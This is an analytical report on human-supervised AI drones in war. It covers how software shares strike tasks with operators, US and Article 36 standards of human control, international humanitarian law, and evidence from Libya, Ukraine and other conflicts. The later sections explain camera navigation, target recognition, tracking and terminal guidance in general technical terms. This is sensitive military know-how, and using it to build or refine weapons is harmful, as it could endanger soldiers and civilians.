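# Human-supervised AI drones in war: how supervision works and the risk that remains to soldiers and civilians

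## AI-assisted drones, the steps of a strike and the place of the human

An AI-assisted drone is an unmanned aircraft in which software takes over one or a few of the pilot's tasks, such as holding a course, marking vehicles in the video or steering the last stretch of the flight. Armies use armed versions in large numbers, above all in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that drones of all kinds now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of that war. Ukraine and the United States both say that a person decides whether to attack. How much control that decision gives the person depends on what they can see, how long they have to decide, and whether they can still stop the drone afterwards.

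### Kinds of drone

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is small and cheap, usually has four propellers, and is flown by a pilot who sees through its camera. Many carry explosives and do not come back. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, describes FPV drones as a platform more than a weapon, since crews equip the same frame as a one-way attack drone, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay. According to CSIS, a single FPV hit takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone in the group, someone who monitors the sensors and radio interference, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

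A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, homes in on radar transmitters. By contrast, an operator flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive, and their guidance could keep them on the chosen target if the data link failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis.

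Long-range attack drones fly to targets far behind the front, often hundreds of kilometres away. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed. According to CSIS, Russia used about 5,300 drones of this type and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025. In its basic form, a Shahed flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch. That person may have made the decision hours before the explosion, and nobody looks at the target as the drone arrives.

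An interceptor drone destroys other drones in flight. Armies may accept more automation in interceptors than in attacks on the ground because the target has no one aboard and the crew has little time to act.

The AI in all four is narrow, meaning it is trained for one bounded task and has no general ability to reason. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets because the models must run on cheap chips aboard the aircraft and engineers must retrain them quickly as conditions at the front change. Separate pieces of software handle navigation, the final approach and target recognition, which means labelling objects in an image by class, such as tank or truck. Manufacturers sell these functions as modules that fit many airframes. A model trained to find trucks marks a truck on the screen with a box and a label, but it is not trained to determine whether the truck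 carries shells, bread or wounded people.

The word "autonomous" in a brochure or news story doesn't reliably show which step of the strike the software performs. Ukraine had no legal definition of the word when CSIS did its interviews, around the end of 2024, and Ukrainian sources often used it for any unmanned vehicle, or for one that could only navigate by itself. Just Security warns that contractors will often pick whichever term helps them win the contract.

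### The steps of a strike

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to destroying it the kill chain. Lists of the steps vary, but this example has seven. A brigade wants to stop supplies from reaching an enemy position, so a crew sends a drone along the road behind it (search). A dark shape appears in the video (detection), and it turns out to be a military truck and not a farmer's lorry (identification). The next step is the decision to attack this truck now (decision). The drone flies towards the truck (approach) and hits or misses it (strike). Finally, somebody checks whether the truck is out of action and whether anyone else was hurt (assessment), usually through the camera of a second drone, since the first has destroyed itself.

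Software can do at least part of every step. The table shows three illustrative ways to divide the work between people and software on that same road. Real units mix them.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Pilot flies along the road | Software flies a set pattern | Software flies a set pattern |
| Detect | Pilot or software notices a shape | Software | Software |
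| Identify | Software suggests "truck", operator checks | Software labels it, operator watches | Software |
| Decide | Operator selects this truck | Software selects it, operator can veto | Software selects it |
| Approach | Pilot or guidance software steers | Software steers, operator can call it off | Software steers |
| Hit | Drone detonates | Drone detonates | Drone detonates |
| Assess | Crew watches through a second drone | Crew watches through a second drone | Crew checks later, if it can |

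The fourth row matters most. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack once the weapon is on its way. From here on, a "supervised strike" means one in which a person selected or approved the particular target.

These terms describe who decides, but they don't specify what happens in the later steps. Software can "lock" onto the truck, which means it starts tracking the truck and can follow it without the pilot. If jamming (deliberate radio interference) then cuts the link, the person who picked the truck still counts as in the loop but cannot stop the drone in the last seconds.

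The same drone can also fall into different categories on different missions. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in while the drone runs the whole mission. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each target, which would put the human in the loop. Just Security compares the two statements and concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act. An outsider could not tell from the hardware alone which statement described a given mission.

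Evidence for the last column is weaker. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a loitering munition Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. The CSIS paper is inconsistent, stating first that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a report that ten Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. That report relies on one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

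### The US definition of an autonomous weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system. The most often cited definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. Engaging a target means attacking it, while selecting, according to the directive's glossary, means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack.

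A drone that steers itself into a truck after an operator has marked the truck on a screen engages its target without further help, but it falls outside the definition because the operator selected the target. The department classes it as a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only what an operator has selected. Under the glossary, such a weapon may use software to acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself over the last stretch (terminal guidance), as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. Software may therefore perform nearly all the tasks in the table's first column without making the weapon autonomous in the American sense.

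A weapon can lock on after launch and still count as semi-autonomous. The department then relies on the crew's procedures to make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, only the chosen targets are in its view. The procedures don't guarantee this, and a crew can make mistakes.

The operator may also select a group of targets, which makes the definition harder to apply. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not, since the software could then pick any example it came across. For this reason, the Harpy, which attacks radar transmitters as a class, was arguably autonomous three decades ago. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives.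 The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the commander has in effect selected something close to "any tank in this area".

Human-on-the-loop weapons are also hard to classify. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates full autonomy with a human out of the loop and contrasts it with weapons that an operator supervises. The directive, however, counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they can attack without further input, even though a person may override them. Autonomous weapons normally need extra approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts some supervised ones, such as those that defend a staffed base against a sudden or massed attack and select only objects, not people, as targets. An interceptor drone guarding such a base could qualify.

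All of this is the 2023 wording. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once, as well as the munition. This would matter when a program selects a truck and passes the target to a drone that only executes instructions, because an inspector who looked only at the drone would miss the software that made the selection.

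### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to a drone strike whatever the software does. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out three duties under this law that come up repeatedly.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. An army ammunition truck is a lawful target, but a civilian bread van is not, even if it is the same model and the same green. The law also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so an attack can be unlawful even when the label "soldier" is correct.

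Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the truck has parked beside a crowded market, destroying one load of supplies would not justify killing dozens of shoppers. Attacking a rocket launcher that is about to fire, with one passer-by near it, is a much closer case, and no formula resolves it. The British group Article 36, which works to limit harm from weapons, argued in *Killer Robots* (2013) that nobody can explain where harm becomes excessive and that deciding this takes a moral judgement.

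Precaution means doing what is feasible before and during the attack to check the target and spare civilians. The crew might wait until the truck has left the village, or use a smaller charge. If a school bus pulls alongside, the crew must call off the attack if it still can. Once a drone has locked on and lost its link, no one can call off the attack, so the crew has to weigh the risk that a bus will appear before handing control to the drone.

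Sources disagree on whether the law requires a human to make these judgements. Small Wars Journal states flatly that it does. A 2011 doctrine note from the British Ministry of Defence said that an aircraft that fired on the basis of its own sensors would be "entirely legal", provided its control system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 called this naive, but conceded that existing rules do not explicitly ban such weapons or require human control of every attack.

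### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The group Article 36 proposed requiring "meaningful human control", a term that UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits it with coining. In its April 2013 paper, the group was responding to the British government, which had told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but found it too loose. Somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so on a generous reading every weapon is under human control. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out that reading.

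The paper lists three elements, as a minimum:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the area, why something has come up as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, at once and later.
- Action: a person does something positive to start the attack. Failing to object is not enough.
- Accountability: the people who judged the information and carried out the attack answer for the result.

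Later lists often add that the technology must be predictable and that a person must be able to intervene in time. In the truck example, an operator who taps a highlighted box has supplied the required action. But if the picture was too poor to tell an army truck from a farmer's, the operator lacked the required information, and the tap adds little human control.

Article 36 also insisted on human control over each individual attack. One attack may cover several objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. In November 2013 the group asked diplomats in Geneva, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. Campaigners and some states adopted the phrase "meaningful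 human control", but states still disagree about whether to write any such standard into a binding treaty.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term. A commander who sends a weapon into a marked area for a fixed hour, after thinking hard about who is likely to be there, may have met that standard. Article 36's test would also require someone to know why a particular truck had been identified as a target and to take a positive step to start the attack on it.

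## How AI-assisted drones have been used in recent wars

To apply either the American or the Article 36 standard to a real attack, an investigator has to know what the software did, what the person did, and how good the evidence is for both. News reports make this hard because they use "drone", and lately "AI drone", for weapons that work in different ways.

Many drones carry no AI that affects the strike. A pilot flies an ordinary FPV drone by hand until it hits. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, people were still steering these machines by remote control.

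Other drones fly by themselves but do not recognise objects. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) cites analysts who say that the Shahed-136 cannot hit a moving target because it flies to preset coordinates. A drone is AI-assisted when software interprets its sensor data, for instance by recognising a vehicle or following it across the picture.

Loitering munitions can belong to any of these groups. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 models from ten countries. All 24 appeared able to navigate by themselves to some extent, and manufacturers or other sources described at least eight as having target recognition. Most manufacturers said that a person must approve each target, and most models reportedly let the operator call off an attack. Bode and Watts could not verify these claims from public material. They also concluded that the weapons seemed to have a "latent capability"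 to find and strike targets without further human action. If so, the human role depends on settings and orders that outsiders don't see.

### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in a war over Nagorno-Karabakh from 27 September to 10 November 2020. It used at least three Israeli-designed loitering munitions, the Harop, the Orbiter 1K and the SkyStriker. Azerbaijan had already used the Harop in the same conflict in 2016. Armenia fielded a loitering munition of its own, with little apparent effect.

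Much of the publicity went to a different aircraft, the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which Azerbaijan used to destroy air defences and tanks. A crew on the ground flies the TB2 by remote control, watches the target through its camera, releases guided weapons and then flies the aircraft home. The war's reputation as a preview of AI warfare therefore rests partly on a drone whose crew aimed its weapons.

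Software did more of the flying in the loitering munitions. Elbit Systems advertises that its SkyStriker navigates by itself while cruising and circling. Elbit calls the weapon "fully autonomous" but also describes its targets as "operator-designated", which would put a person in the loop. One Elbit official compared the operator's work to dragging and dropping an icon on a screen. The Harop is harder to classify because it can attack in two ways. An operator can pick a target through its camera, or the weapon can home in on a radar signal, in which case a person may not have chosen that particular radar.

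The types of weapon are well documented, and Azerbaijan published video of many strikes. The videos show what a weapon hit, but not whether a person or a program aimed it. The main public evidence on how operators and software divided the work is what manufacturers say about their own products. This evidence supports the claim that Azerbaijan used weapons able to fly and wait by themselves, probably with an operator choosing most of the targets. It does not support some analysts' claim that the war was a turning point for AI in targeting.

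### Libya, 2020: the Kargu-2

The best-known claim that a drone attacked people on its own comes from a single paragraph in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country. The paragraph is about an offensive that the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord in Tripoli announced on 27 March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar.

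According to the Panel, remotely piloted armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It named STM's Kargu-2 as one of these autonomous weapons and also mentioned other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that weighs about 7 kilograms and can fly for half an hour. The Panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to the operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

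This allegation is serious but imprecise. The "or" means a reader cannot tell which of the weapons struck any given convoy. A drone that doesn't need a link may still have had one, with an operator watching and choosing targets. The Panel gave no date, place or target for any individual Kargu-2 strike. The report's table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 simply as a "loitering munition", identified on 27 May 2020 and supplied by Turkey.

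The Panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, though people may well have died in these attacks. Many readers thought it had reported deaths, because the next paragraph mentions "significant casualties". In context, those words refer to Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which the drones were destroying. The Verge, a technology news site, took them to mean Haftar's forces, but still pointed out that the Panel had not said outright that unsupervised machines killed people. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprinted the article for the Red Cross's legal casebook. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) made the same point about deaths as The Verge.

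The sourcing is thin too. A footnote to the Panel's account of the campaign lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published studies, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French defence site's analysis, noted that the experts had gathered their material mostly from a distance because of the fighting and the pandemic. It also raised the objection that seems to me hardest to answer, which is how anyone could know that the drones flew without an operator if nobody on the spot had equipment to intercept their radio signals.

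Turkish officials and the manufacturer denied the allegation. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official Demir said that the Turkish Armed Forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order. But the Panel was writing about forces affiliated with the Libyan government, and a Turkish procedure does not show what a Libyan crew did. Hakan Güleryüz, then chief executive of the manufacturer STM, said that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pushed the button.

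In a 2018 promotional video, STM called the Kargu an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" and showed it apparently identifying a parked pick-up truck and then striking it. After the Panel's report came out, STM dropped "autonomous" from its description, claimed autonomy only for navigation, and wrote that the operator performs the strike. Bode and Watts, who traced these changes, think the technology itself probably did not change. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy before the report and a reason to play it down afterward, so neither description is good evidence of what happened in Libya.

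Specialists read the paragraph differently. Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that it "heavily implies" the use of machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but saw no proof that it had. He also noted that rockets and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute any casualty to one weapon. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* considered it most likely that the drones could pick out moving objects in video, perhaps telling people from cars, but could not set priorities or make legal judgements. People had at least programmed the mission, but it is not known whether anyone approved each target.

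Libya also had loitering munitions other than the Kargu-2. The Panel listed the transfer of an Israeli-made Harpy, identified in April 2020, but did not name the state responsible or record an attack in that entry. The Harpy fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon better than the Kargu-2 does. A photograph from April 2020 also showed a Polish Warmate, which may have been damaged before anyone could use it.

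### Ukraine since 2022

In Ukraine, AI-assisted drones went from small batches to regular purchases. CSIS reported that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. That is about one in 200, but the ratio is rough because it compares purchases with production.

The figures for 2026 are much larger, but they cover all drones:

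- In July, President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, reported.
- In August, Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) put the output of long-range drones at about 300 a day, with a plan to reach 1,000.
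- In September, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones accounted for 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*.
- In October, the defence ministry announced that drone orders placed by its procurement agency had risen to 5.5 times their level a year earlier, and deliveries to almost 3.7 times. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reported the announcement under a headline about production, but the ministry had counted contracts and deliveries.

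All four come from Ukrainian officials or the Ukrainian defence press, and none separates AI-assisted drones from the rest. Applying the 2024 share to 10 million drones would give 50,000 AI-assisted drones, but there is no reason to think the share stayed the same. AI-assisted drones are also hard to count because the AI comes as an add-on module, so two drones with the same frame and name may differ in whether they can follow a target.

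According to the CSIS interviews, by the end of 2024 the software took over single tasks but typically did not carry out a whole attack from search to strike. Ukrainian officers and manufacturers told CSIS that a person decided whether to attack and could override the software. They were describing normal practice, and they have an interest in making it sound responsible. Their long-term aim is to automate everything except the decision to attack.

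Russian drones vary more in how much they do without a person. The Lancet-3, a loitering munition, can reportedly receive target information from a separate reconnaissance drone, so one crew may find a target for another to attack. If any Russian drone has attacked a target that no person chose, it was probably the V2U. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us in concluding that Russia "has likely fielded" a fully autonomous system.

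More physical evidence has come from the war in Ukraine than from the other wars because each side recovers the other's drones. Bondar counted 705 AI-relevant parts from Russian drones, including processors, memory and sensors. Such parts show that a drone could run recognition software, but not whether an operator picked the target in a particular strike.

Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* in October that both armies use AI-powered drones and that Zelensky had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the next year. His forecast implies that he thought people were still leading those decisions.

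### India and Pakistan in 2025, Iran in 2026

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and both sent drones across the border. India used Harops against Pakistani air defences. Pakistan's military said on 8 May that it had shot down 25 of them. India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night. It said the first wreckage suggested they were Turkish Songars, armed drones that an operator flies remotely.

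Each of these numbers comes from the side under attack, which had reasons to exaggerate the threat or its own success. The numbers also don't show how crews chose their targets. Pakistan's count, for example, doesn't separate Harops that an operator guided by camera from those that homed in on a radar. The clash is good evidence that two nuclear-armed states now use such weapons against each other, but it provides little evidence about AI or supervision.

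Long-range one-way drones played a large part in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Iran launched Shaheds at Israel and at Gulf states, and the United States used LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modelled on the Shahed, in combat for the first time. US Central Command had earlier described LUCAS as designed to operate autonomously, but a drone that only flies a planned route can fit that description. With such weapons, the human decision is normally the choice of aim point before launch. The use of these drones is well established, but public descriptions do not make clear how much their software could do on arrival. AI also reportedly helped staff draw up target lists for the war, but that is an earlier step, and a strike from such a list could just as well use a missile with no AI aboard.

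### Sudan, the Sahel and other small wars

In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have both used drones heavily since their war began in April 2023. The army has flown Iranian Mohajer-6 and Turkish Bayraktar aircraft, whose crews watch a video feed and release weapons. The Rapid Support Forces have used Chinese-made long-range drones and small quadcopters that drop munitions. In the Sahel, the governments of Mali and Burkina Faso have bought Bayraktars, while the jihadist coalition JNIM has attached explosives to commercial drones.

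Most of these drones are remotely piloted or hand-flown. Investigators can identify the aircraft, and sometimes the supplier, from wreckage and satellite images, but they can rarely tell what software it was running. Reports of a "drone war" in Sudan or Mali are therefore not evidence that AI was used in targeting. Having a human pilot does not guarantee that civilians are protected either, since a pilot with a clear view can still attack a market or a funeral.

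These wars differ from the war in Ukraine in ways that affect supervision, starting with who supplies the weapons. Ukraine builds most of its own drones, and its engineers retrain the software as the front changes. A buyer in a small war usually gets a finished product and may depend on foreign advisers, as the Tripoli government depended on Turkish ones. The advisers may know the weapon's limits better than the local commander who orders the strike. Local assembly only partly reduces this dependence. Azerbaijan has a licence to make the Orbiter 1K, and an Indian company has reportedly built SkyStrikers since 2021, but both designs are Israeli.

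Skilled pilots are scarce, and AI assistance makes them less necessary. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. This is a great advantage for a short-handed army, but it also means that someone can be able to launch an attack long before they have learned to tell a fighter from a herder with a rifle, or when to hold back.

Jamming is a main reason to let software steer drones through the last stretch of an attack in Ukraine. Where the enemy has few jammers, a pilot can usually keep the link, so there is less need for the software and a better chance of calling off a bad attack. But forces can't assume the enemy will have few jammers. The Panel reported that in Libya a Turkish-made Koral jamming system neutralised the drones on Haftar's side.

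The law binds armed groups as well as states, but a militia seldom has a lawyer to consult before a strike or staff to review mistakes. IISS's *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021) noted that some non-state groups favour small, crude, hobby-type aircraft. The immediate problem with these is more likely to be a poor camera, an improvised bomb and the lack of anyone with the authority or wish to stop a strike than an advanced algorithm.

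Outside monitoring is weakest in the same places. If investigators cannot reach the site, they rely on photographs, witnesses and the warring sides' accounts. Witnesses can describe the drone and the damage, but UNIDIR pointed out that autonomous and non-autonomous drones look the same. UNIDIR expected the first users of autonomous weapons to be those willing to accept very imperfect ones, rather than the rich and cautious states that lead in developing them.

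Bode and Watts cite an estimate that the number of countries producing loitering munitions rose from 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022. The electronics are even easier to obtain than the munitions. The AI-related parts that Bondar traced in Russian drones were mostly commercial-grade, and more than half came from companies based in the United States, despite sanctions and export controls. An armed group would not need weapons-grade chips, but it would still need software and people able to adapt it.

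## What the software does and what the operator does

The software aboard an AI-assisted drone can work out the drone's position, label what the camera shows, follow a chosen object from frame to frame, and steer into that object. A drone may have only some of these functions. The Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, follows an object and steers into it but does not classify it, according to Bondar. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for interceptors that hunt Shaheds. The module finds drones in a thermal image and outlines them in green, while the pilot flies and decides when to attack, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's arms industry. A Molniya operator and an interceptor pilot therefore make very different decisions.

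### Navigation by camera

A jammer can drown out the satellite signal that a drone uses to find its position. As one substitute, a camera photographs the ground below, and software finds the drone's position by searching satellite images loaded before take-off for the place that best matches the photograph. The autopilot then compares that position with the planned route and corrects the course.

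Between matches, the software can estimate the drone's movement from how far features on the ground have shifted from one frame to the next. This method, called visual odometry, works without a stored map, but small errors add up. If the estimate is off by 1 percent, a drone that has flown 100 kilometres could be a kilometre from where its software places it, so a long flight needs fresh matches with the map.

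Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Officials refused to tell CSIS how the drones do it. An industry representative said that some drones match camera images to stored terrain data and follow routes with more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners lay out to avoid air defences.

People still choose the target and the route, usually long before launch. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has hit Russian oil refineries, said he receives a 15-to-20-page plan that describes the target and sets out the mission minute by minute. He doesn't know the analysts who write it. When CSIS did its interviews, the Lyutyi could fly parts of its route by itself, but operators mostly flew the final approach by hand.

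Camera navigation fails when the picture contains too little to match. Fog and darkness hide the ground, and a snowfield looks much the same everywhere. The American maker Skydio told CSIS that its camera navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because from higher up the cameras did not pick up enough distinct features. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres. After a navigation error, a drone that searches for targets on arrival may search the wrong village.

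### From a picture to a label

Target recognition software marks objects in a video frame with boxes, each with a label and a score. The frame is a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. The recogniser is usually a neural network, a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values called weights.

Engineers set the weights by training. They give the network thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around vehicles and labeled each one by type. Whenever the network's output differs from the human label, the training program changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the network's early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to combinations of them, such as a row of wheels or a turret. The last layer gives each box a score for every class in the training set.

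Suppose the software scores a box 0.81 for "truck", 0.12 for "tank" and 0.07 for "car", and the screen shows "truck, 81%". The score measures how well the pixels fit the patterns from training, not the chance that the box contains a truck. Finding out how often boxes with that score really contain trucks requires a test on new pictures, and the result may change when the leaves fall or the unit moves to a city.

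The network also assigns only the classes on its list. If the training set included no tractors, the network will label a tractor as something else or draw no box around it.

Someone also has to choose the minimum score at which a box appears on the screen. A low threshold produces more false boxes, and a high one leaves out more real vehicles. A manufacturer or technician may have set the threshold weeks earlier, so the operator may be relying on a setting they did not choose and cannot see.

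Developers also choose which classes of object the software identifies. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its software identifies infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defences, armoured vehicles and tanks. A label for civilian cars could help a crew avoid them, but it could equally help a crew find them to attack, because both armies use civilian vehicles near the front.

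CSIS reported that recognition range had grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. In a 1,280-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 40-degree field of view, a 7-metre truck seen from the side would be about 41 pixels long at 300 metres, 12 at 1 kilometre and 6 at 2 kilometres. Twelve pixels may be enough to tell a truck from a bush, but not to make out a red cross on its door.

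The longer range gives the operator more time. At 80 kilometres an hour, a typical top speed for a large FPV drone, the drone covers 1 kilometre in 45 seconds and 300 metres in less than 14. But the picture is least clear during the extra half-minute, and an operator who selects the truck as soon as the box appears doesn't benefit from the better view later.

Other evidence on range is less favourable. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that follows the war daily. Differences between cameras may explain the conflicting evidence, as many FPV drones still send poor analogue video because it is cheap and reliable. The CSIS study is inconsistent about decoys. Its summary says that AI software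 counters decoys and camouflage, but a later passage says that inflatable tanks and fake guns confuse both the software and its operators. I would rely on the later passage, since the study also says that the software in use was limited to basic recognition and tracking.

The operator therefore checks the label against the picture and decides whether to attack. The V2U, the Russian drone that reportedly selects its own targets, removes that check. Bondar reports that it runs YOLOv5, a freely available recognition network, but also that it recognises vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". These statements are hard to reconcile, because YOLOv5 normally assigns a class to every object it detects. The developers may have changed the network, or the description may be imprecise.

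### Following pixels after lock

When the operator selects an object, a second kind of program, called a tracker, starts. The simplest tracker stores the patch of pixels inside the selected box. When the next frame arrives, about a thirtieth of a second later, it searches near the old position for the most similar patch and moves the box there. It then usually updates the stored patch, because the truck grows and turns in the picture as the drone approaches.

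The tracker takes a starting box and a stream of video, and it produces a new box position for every frame. A person or another program has to supply the starting box, whereas a recogniser can find a truck in a single photograph. The tracker does not need to classify what is in the box, so it will follow a truck, a cow or a moving shadow in the same way.

A tracker can follow a turning truck because it keeps updating its record of what the truck looks like, but this updating can also make it lose the truck. If smoke covers the truck for several frames, the tracker may store the smoke as the target's new appearance. Each new frame then matches the last one well, so the software may not detect the error.

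Footage from early 2024 shows a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, lock onto an armoured vehicle, turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. ISW lists this among reported glitches in the Lancet's lock-on mode. A correct choice of target at the moment of lock did not guarantee that the drone would hit it, though the footage cannot establish whether the tracker, the steering or a person caused the turn.

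The Molniya's software works similarly. Once the operator has picked a target, the software searches for a moving object that contrasts with its background and keeps steering the drone towards it. Bondar describes this as a deliberate choice to give up sophisticated recognition in exchange for robustness and low computing needs.

More complex systems combine several programs. In a demonstration for CSIS, The Fourth Law's pilot put a moving truck in the enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around it. One program then tracked the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. The outline helps the drone stay on the same object, but the pilot can't use it to check whether that object is the right target.

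### Steering the last stretch

Terminal guidance steers the drone using the tracker's box. If the box drifts to the left of the picture, the software turns the drone left, making such corrections many times a second. It uses the box's position and readings of the drone's speed and tilt to send commands to the motors or control surfaces. Ukrainian crews often call this "last-mile" navigation, though it may cover much less than a mile. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module takes over for the last 500 metres, or about 22 seconds at 80 kilometres an hour.

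CSIS describes how a pilot normally uses the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The pilot flies the drone to the area, looks for a target in an enlarged section of the video, confirms it by eye and activates the lock. The software can then finish the attack alone. If the radio link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly to change the exact point of impact.

Software has an advantage over a remote pilot because it works without radio delay. Operators told CSIS that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot steering by the screen aims behind it.

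The guidance can still miss. Makers told CSIS that the drone will probably hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point. Crews describe this accuracy as a "reasonable radius". Ukrainian developers had trouble with moving targets in 2025, according to ISW, although the VGI-9 supposedly hits vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Steering is even harder against other aircraft. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, said the main difficulty with an interceptor is controlling it at high speed in thin, turbulent air, more than finding the Shahed in the image.

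Terminal guidance also makes a mistaken choice of target more dangerous. A pilot who picks the wrong truck and flies by hand may miss it or notice the mistake on the way in. Good guidance makes the drone more likely to hit whichever truck the pilot picked, even if it is the wrong one.

Outside observers can find it hard to tell whether guidance software was steering a drone at all. A Lancet operator told Russian television about an aid called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" in the last phase. The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, has credited the weapon with hitting a fast Ukrainian sea drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of the hit told Bondar that the flight path looked more like a person was steering, so it is doubtful that the hit is evidence of what the software can do.

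### Why the models are small, and what jamming has to do with it

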